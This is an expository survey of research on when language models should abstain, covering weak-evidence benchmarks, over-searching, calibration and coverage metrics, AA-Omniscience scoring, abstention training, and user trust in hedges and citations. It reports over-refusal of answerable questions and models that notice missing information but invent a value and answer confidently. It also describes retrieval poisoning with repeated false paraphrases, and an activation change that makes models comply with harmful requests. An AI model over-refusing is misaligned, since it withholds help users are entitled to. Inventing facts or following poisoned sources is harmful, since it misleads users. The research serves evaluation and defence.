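Evidence can be weak because the search found nothing relevant, because the sources support only part of the answer, or because they disagree. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested how models handle such flaws. They took questions that models could answer from the documents provided, then altered the question or the documents in one of six ways. Three of them match the kinds of weak evidence above:

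- **Missing information.** The question asks for a chief executive's name, and the document no longer gives it.
- **Too little detail.** The question asks for a city's average income, and the document gives two people's salaries.
- **Contradiction.** One sentence puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million.

The other changes made the question ambiguous, gave it a false premise, or turned it into a matter of opinion that facts can't settle. A good model should still answer the versions with only a slight flaw, but refuse the rest and give the right reason.

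Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model on questions with a single document, refusing correctly 73.0% of the time. On questions with several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made on the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models handled missing information best and hardly ever recognised when the problem was too little detail. They often mislabelled other flaws as missing information, which would send a user looking for another document when the problem was a contradiction in the one they had.

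These were models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also have trouble with flawed evidence. *EviBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about products, found that five closed models, including GPT-5.4, did worse when evidence was both missing and conflicting than when it was only conflicting.

When the evidence supports only part of an answer, the model can still give that part. It could report the two salaries and say that they aren't enough to establish an average for the city. A single score for the whole response can't encourage this very well, because it has to count the response as either an answer or an abstention. Grading each claim separately would reward the salaries and penalise an invented average.

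When sources conflict, a model can treat the repetition of a claim as confirmation. Yang and colleagues added up to eight paraphrases of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. With eight paraphrases, various models and search agents switched to the false answer on 58–73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Adding eight paraphrases of the true claim raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%.

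The main problem was finding the evidence. On questions they had originally answered correctly, agents gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they retrieved the true passage and 70% to 85% of the time when they did not. The paraphrases filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching once a page stated an answer. Yang and colleagues' training cut switching to 29% for Qwen2.5 7B. Their agent was still poor at choosing when to abstain. It abstained on 38% of questions when the true passage was missing and on 28% when it was present.

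### Searches that add cost without adding safety

When an agent finds only weak evidence, searching more can help only if the answer is available somewhere. No search will reveal who will be president of the United States in 2075. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the abstention rate on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%.

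Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight went from about 53% to 50%, so search reduced abstention only slightly for most models. Search also doubled the weighted token count per correct response, counting an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct. This count adds the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search.

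The pattern was clearest when Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19. Accuracy rose sharply with one search and levelled off after about seven, while abstention kept getting worse and the cost kept rising. Searching noisy web text instead of Wikipedia made each correct response 3.6 times as expensive but barely changed abstention.

One reason may be that people rarely write pages about what nobody knows. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents gave any sign that there was no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the documents gave such a sign, and at most 20% of the time when none did. This comparison can't establish that the documents caused the difference, because models may recognise well-known false premises more easily anyway. Adding ten artificial documents about each question's answerability raised abstention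 by only 3.6 points, perhaps partly because the search tool ranked them too low. Showing the models examples of good abstentions raised abstention by 13 points across six models and reduced the cost, but lowered accuracy by about two points.

As with the mathematics models, rewarding search agents only for correct answers makes them less willing to abstain. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen2.5 7B model before and after such training, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but abstentions fell from 19% to 4%. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents' own assessments of what they find rarely lead them to stop searching.

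A developer can penalise unnecessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) has the model attempt each training question with and without search, and penalises searches on questions it can answer alone. The penalty has to be balanced against the citation reward, because a model that answers from memory has no page to cite. With a bonus of 0.5 for a supporting source and a penalty of 0.1 per search, a model that already knows the answer should search up to four times for a source, if it is sure to find one. A flat penalty would also worsen the problem with repeated false claims, since the agents in those tests needed to search for longer.

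## Checking the trained model

A developer who has trained a model to abstain, state its confidence or cite sources still has to test it on new questions. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two invented models in this table. Both answer 45 of 100 questions correctly, but one is much more useful than the other.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 45 / 45 / 10 | 45 / 15 / 40 |
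| Correct when 90% confident | 33 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Correct when 60% confident | 12 of 30 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct when forced to answer after abstaining | 2 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| **Measurements** | | |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 45% | 15% |
| Calibration error | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Correct answers withheld | 2 of 47 (4%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

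A model can usually raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by answering fewer of them, so a fair comparison requires equal coverage. Of Model A's 60 most confident answers, 33 (55%) are correct, compared with 75% of Model B's 60 answers, so Model B's lead does not come only from answering fewer questions.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly measures how many errors reach users. Accuracy on answered questions doesn't measure this, because a model that answered only 20 questions at Model B's 75% accuracy would give 5 wrong answers, while Model B gives 15. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 30.

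The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Model A gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 55% of them are right, a gap of 35 points. It gives 30 answers with 60% confidence and 40% of them are right, a gap of 20 points. Its calibration error is (60 × 0.35 + 30 × 0.20) / 90 = 0.30. Model B has no gap at 90% confidence and a gap of 15 points at 60%, so its calibration error is 0.05.

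AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of Model B's 45 correct answers with each of its 15 wrong ones gives 675 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 396 pairs, and the two are tied in 243, which count half, so the AUROC is 517.5 / 675, or 0.77.

### Forcing an answer after each abstention

Model B does better on every measurement so far, but none shows how many correct answers it withheld. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its best guess after each abstention. In the example, 20 of Model B's 40 guesses are right, so by abstaining it withheld 31% of the correct answers it could have given.

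Whether Model B should have answered depends on the penalty for errors. Half of its forced answers are right, so answering all 40 questions would leave its score unchanged at a penalty of 1. Its score would rise from 40 to 53 at a penalty of one third and fall from 0 to −40 at a penalty of 3. The 50% accuracy could come from 20 questions that the model always gets right and 20 that it always gets wrong. Asking the model for its confidence in each forced answer helps to tell such groups apart.

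Zong and colleagues score abstention as the share of would-be errors the model withholds minus the share of would-be correct answers it withholds. A model that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random scores about 0. Model A withholds 8 of 53 errors and 2 of 47 correct answers, so it scores 0.11. Model B withholds 20 of 35 errors and 20 of 65 correct answers, so it scores 0.26.

Forced answers are an imperfect guide because they can change with the prompt. When Moon compared models' abstentions with their own estimates of whether they were right, the results depended on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts. The choice of grader also mattered. On 240 hand-labelled replies, a model judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time, while a program that matched names and phrases agreed only 84%.

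A real test also needs more than 100 questions. With 100, the margin of error on an accuracy of 45% is about ten percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it is about three.

### How AA-Omniscience scores an abstention

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test mentioned at the start, uses the same counts. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The benchmark then reports two main figures besides accuracy:

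net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Model A would have a net score of 0 and a hallucination rate of 82%, while Model B would have 30 and 27%. Partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8, count the same as abstentions in both formulas. A model could therefore improve its figures by giving a rounder number when it is unsure of the exact one.

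| AA-Omniscience | Launch, November 2025 | September 2026 | Version 1.1, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Highest accuracy | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |

At launch, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 tested. The September scores are Artificial Analysis' figures for the original version. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on it, so the table understates the progress.

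The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves, because it is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and 79% correctly, so its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining, its rate would be 12/20, or 60%.

This also affects Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The extra correct answers would add 0.10 points to Fable 5.2's index for accuracy but subtract 0.14 for the hallucination rate, so its overall score would fall slightly. The net score doesn't have this problem, since an extra correct answer always raises it.

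A lower hallucination rate can also come with more abstention on answerable questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight leading models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised Astra's abstention rate by only 11.1 percentage points. This was still the largest increase among the eight models, which averaged about five points.

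Some of Astra's abstentions may have been justified, because a model can be unsure even when the right answer is among the options. Making Astra answer those questions would show how many abstentions were unjustified. But an abstention rate of 63% is little evidence of whether a model can recognise that every option is wrong.

### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

AA-Omniscience contains only questions with known answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tests models on more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that they should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training or leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much medicine to give it.

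The main measurement is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would get 100%, so the researchers also checked whether models abstained when they shouldn't, and found they seldom did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judged whether each answer was an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats, partial answers, and a plain "I don't know" as abstentions.

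None of the 20 models, which included GPT-4o and o1, did well on every set of questions. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on questions widely known to be unanswered to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

Training models to reason before answering made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, built by other developers, with the ordinary models they were based on. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It was lower even in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate on answerable questions. They often noted in their reasoning that information was missing, then made up a value and gave a definite answer.

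They also followed one model through its training stages. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention, which fits what Shi and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct answers.

Later studies had similar results. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 robot tasks, each with an image and an instruction. Three sizes of GPT 5.4 abstained about equally often, and all of them abstained less when they used more reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the main models tested, abstained on only 39% of the tasks.

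### One example that changed when a model abstains

If a model already detects that information is missing, training may only need to make it act on that. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained a model to do this using a single question. The question is how much a 36-minute payphone call costs if each minute after the sixteenth costs 20 cents, but the price of the first sixteen minutes isn't given.

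Li and Gu made a frozen copy of the model and told it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if not. The model in training received only the question and wrote 32 responses. At each word of these responses, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next word and adjusted the model in training to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. They repeated this ten times. The method needs neither a reference answer nor a label marking the question as unanswerable.

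The table gives the results on 744 test questions in mathematics, history and science, some from AbstentionBench. "With instruction" means the untrained model received the copy's instruction during the test.

| Correct on answerable questions / abstained on unanswerable ones | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.7% / 53.5% | 90.6% / 47.0% | 92.1% / 47.8% |
| With instruction | 82.6% / 69.6% | 90.3% / 74.8% | 90.0% / 78.7% |
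| After training on 1,120 questions | 85.3% / 67.1% | 90.0% / 76.7% | 91.5% / 79.0% |
| After training on the payphone question | 83.8% / 64.1% | 87.1% / 86.1% | 89.1% / 85.9% |

The two larger models abstained much more often on unanswerable questions, even on graduate-level science. They lost about three points of accuracy on answerable questions, and the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 3.2% of those instead of none. The instruction alone produced most of the gain with a smaller loss of accuracy for that model.

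The missing price in the payphone problem seems to matter more than the arithmetic. When Li and Gu restored the price and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the answerable version, the model did not improve. Questions with missing information and no mathematics worked almost as well as the original problem. Training on one ordinary, answerable arithmetic problem also raised abstention on unanswerable questions, from 47% to 61%, so some of the effect doesn't require a missing fact.

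The result depends on the example and on when training stops. Li and Gu ranked examples by how much the model and its copy initially disagreed. Two other unanswerable questions from the middle of the ranking made the model abstain needlessly on nearly 7% of answerable questions, and two from the bottom had almost no effect. The payphone problem gave the best result but ranked 541st out of 599, so the ranking is not a reliable way to choose an example. The smallest model did best after four updates, when 80.4% of all its responses were right, and fell to 73.1% by the tenth.

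These tests use questions with missing information, so they don't show whether the model would also abstain when asked for a fact it never learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

Such a small change may be easy to undo. Li and Gu did not test this, but in other experiments, training only for accuracy removed most of the refusals in Shi and colleagues' models, and asking for short replies removed most of the abstentions that Moon had trained. Developers should therefore repeat their tests with several prompts and after every later stage of training.

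### Side effects on safety

Models also decline requests because answering would be dangerous. This decision is separate from admitting ignorance, but changing one can affect the other. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three models from different families and found in each a pattern of internal activity common to questions with missing evidence, false premises or no solution.

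Strengthening the pattern made the models abstain on about nine in ten trivia questions they would otherwise have answered. Weakening it made them abstain less, but also made them answer most of a set of harmful requests they would otherwise have declined. The pattern overlaps only partly with the one behind safety refusals. When the researchers removed the overlap, the effect on harmful requests shrank in two of the three models but did not disappear.

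Lim and colleagues changed the models' internal activity directly, so their experiment doesn't show that a change in the reward would have the same effect. They also counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, harmful or not. Li and Gu found that training on the payphone problem left safety refusals intact, but this training made the model abstain more. Training that makes a model abstain less, for example to correct excessive deferral, is the greater concern, and developers should repeat their safety tests after it.

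Forcing a model to abstain can also make it state falsehoods. Lim and colleagues asked Gemma 3 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. When they strengthened the pattern, the model called it a trick question and said that neither man had children. The answer is Cleopatra, but a grader that checked only for abstention would have accepted the response.

### Can a prompt do as well?

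Since training costs money and can have side effects, a trained model should beat methods that leave the model unchanged. One such method, Zong and colleagues' I-CALM, is only a prompt. It tells the model to give its confidence with each answer, lists five principles such as making no assumptions without evidence, and states the payoffs: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know".

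I-CALM was compared on PopQA with a plain prompt, a prompt telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure, and a program that withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence. To make the comparison fair, the program answered the same share of questions as I-CALM.

| Questions answered / wrong among those answers | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 97% / 53.3% | 100% / 44.4% | 96% / 68.3% |
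| "I don't know" if unsure | 29% / 22.0% | 70% / 32.5% | 0.2% / 12.1% |
| Confidence threshold | 56% / 32.3% | 71% / 33.0% | 45% / 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56% / 35.5% | 71% / 32.2% | 45% / 51.5% |

The simple request for "I don't know" made Llama refuse almost everything. I-CALM avoided this. It did clearly better than the confidence threshold with Llama, about as well with Gemini, and worse with GPT-5 mini.

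None of the three models followed the stated payoffs closely. With these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is at least (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 70%, likely to be right. With I-CALM, between 48% and 68% of the answers were right, so every model would have earned more by always abstaining. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.34 points per question, while saying "I don't know" every time would have earned 0.40. With the simple request, it averaged 0.45.

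Results with extreme payoffs suggest that the payoffs work as a general hint to be careful rather than as numbers the model calculates with. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 barely changed the share of wrong answers, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, GPT-5 mini should always have abstained, but it still gave 68% of the correct answers it was capable of giving.

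The prompt is still useful because anyone can use it without access to the model's weights. Removing the request for a confidence level cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%, and removing the payoffs raised it to 76%. A company can adjust how often a model answers by changing the prompt, as long as it measures the result.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A company with a set of labelled questions can choose a confidence threshold more rigorously with CIC, a method Dong and Shinnou (2026) present in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. It works with any score that tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Dong and Shinnou sampled ten answers to each question and scored how much the answers differed in meaning.

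For each possible threshold, the method counts the answers the system would give to the labelled questions and the share that would be wrong. Luck could make this share too low, so the method calculates an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. It then chooses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this limit within the company's target. The simpler of two formulas for the limit is

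observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of answers and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. Suppose 35 of 500 answers are wrong, or 7%, and δ is 5%. The limit is then 12.5%, which fails a 10% target. With 2,000 answers and the same error rate it would be 9.7%, which passes. The other formula uses the exact distribution of the number of errors and gives about 9% even with 500 answers, so it often allows more questions.

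Dong and Shinnou tested the method on 100 random splits of the TriviaQA questions, each time using half of the questions to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

| TriviaQA, exact formula | Errors when answering everything | 10% target: coverage / errors | 5% target: coverage / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 94% / 9.0% | 72% / 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 52% / 8.6% | 24% / 3.8% |
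| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 57% / 8.6% | 30% / 5.7% |

At the 5% target, the method found no acceptable threshold for Qwen in 34 of the 100 divisions, or for Vicuna in 99. The company can learn from this that the model and its uncertainty score cannot reliably meet the target.

Average error rates can hide a limit of the guarantee. Under the guarantee, the method will rarely choose a threshold that breaks the target, but a refusal to choose any threshold counts as a success. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that a threshold is safe once the method has found one. In the only division where the method found a threshold for Vicuna at the 5% target, 5.7% of Vicuna's answers were wrong.

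The proof also assumes that the thresholds are fixed in advance and that each has a stricter limit, to allow for testing many. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou tried every score in the data as a threshold, without the stricter limit. They justify this shortcut on the grounds that errors tend to change steadily with the threshold, but the shortcut makes the guarantee less exact.

The error rate depends on what the grader counts as an error. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer whose wording was similar enough to the reference, and Llama 3.1 8B got 88.5% right. The similar Llama 3 8B got 63% right in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. The set-ups differ, but a guaranteed 10% error rate is much less reassuring if the grader is lenient.

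Finally, the labelled questions must resemble the ones people will ask. Moon's thresholds were set on trivia and failed on more obscure subjects, and a guarantee based on the trivia questions would not have prevented this. Such a guarantee also covers only the average error rate. A hospital system could meet a 10% error target overall while getting a third of its questions about children wrong.

A developer can use both methods to judge a trained model. If the model answers 60% of questions, for example, the fair comparison is with the untrained model, using a threshold at which it also answers 60%. Training was worthwhile if the trained model gives fewer wrong answers, including on subjects its training did not cover.

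### What readers do with hedges and citations

Better figures help only if readers respond to the model's signals. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

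In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues found in experiments that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty. The model therefore has to express its doubt openly, because removing words such as "definitely" is unlikely to make readers cautious.

The model also has to hedge the answers it is less sure of. Suppose readers accept all of Model B's unhedged answers but reject one in five hedged ones. If the model hedges all 60 of its answers, readers reject 9 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. If it hedges only the 20 answers it has 60% confidence in, they reject about 2 of each.

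Citations can raise trust without giving readers a reason for it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they chose whether to check, so they may have done so because they already had doubts.

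Readers' trust ratings are a poor test of a model trained to cite, because irrelevant links can raise them. A better test is to record whether readers open the sources and how often they accept the model's correct and wrong answers. Good citations should help readers reject wrong answers without making them reject correct ones.
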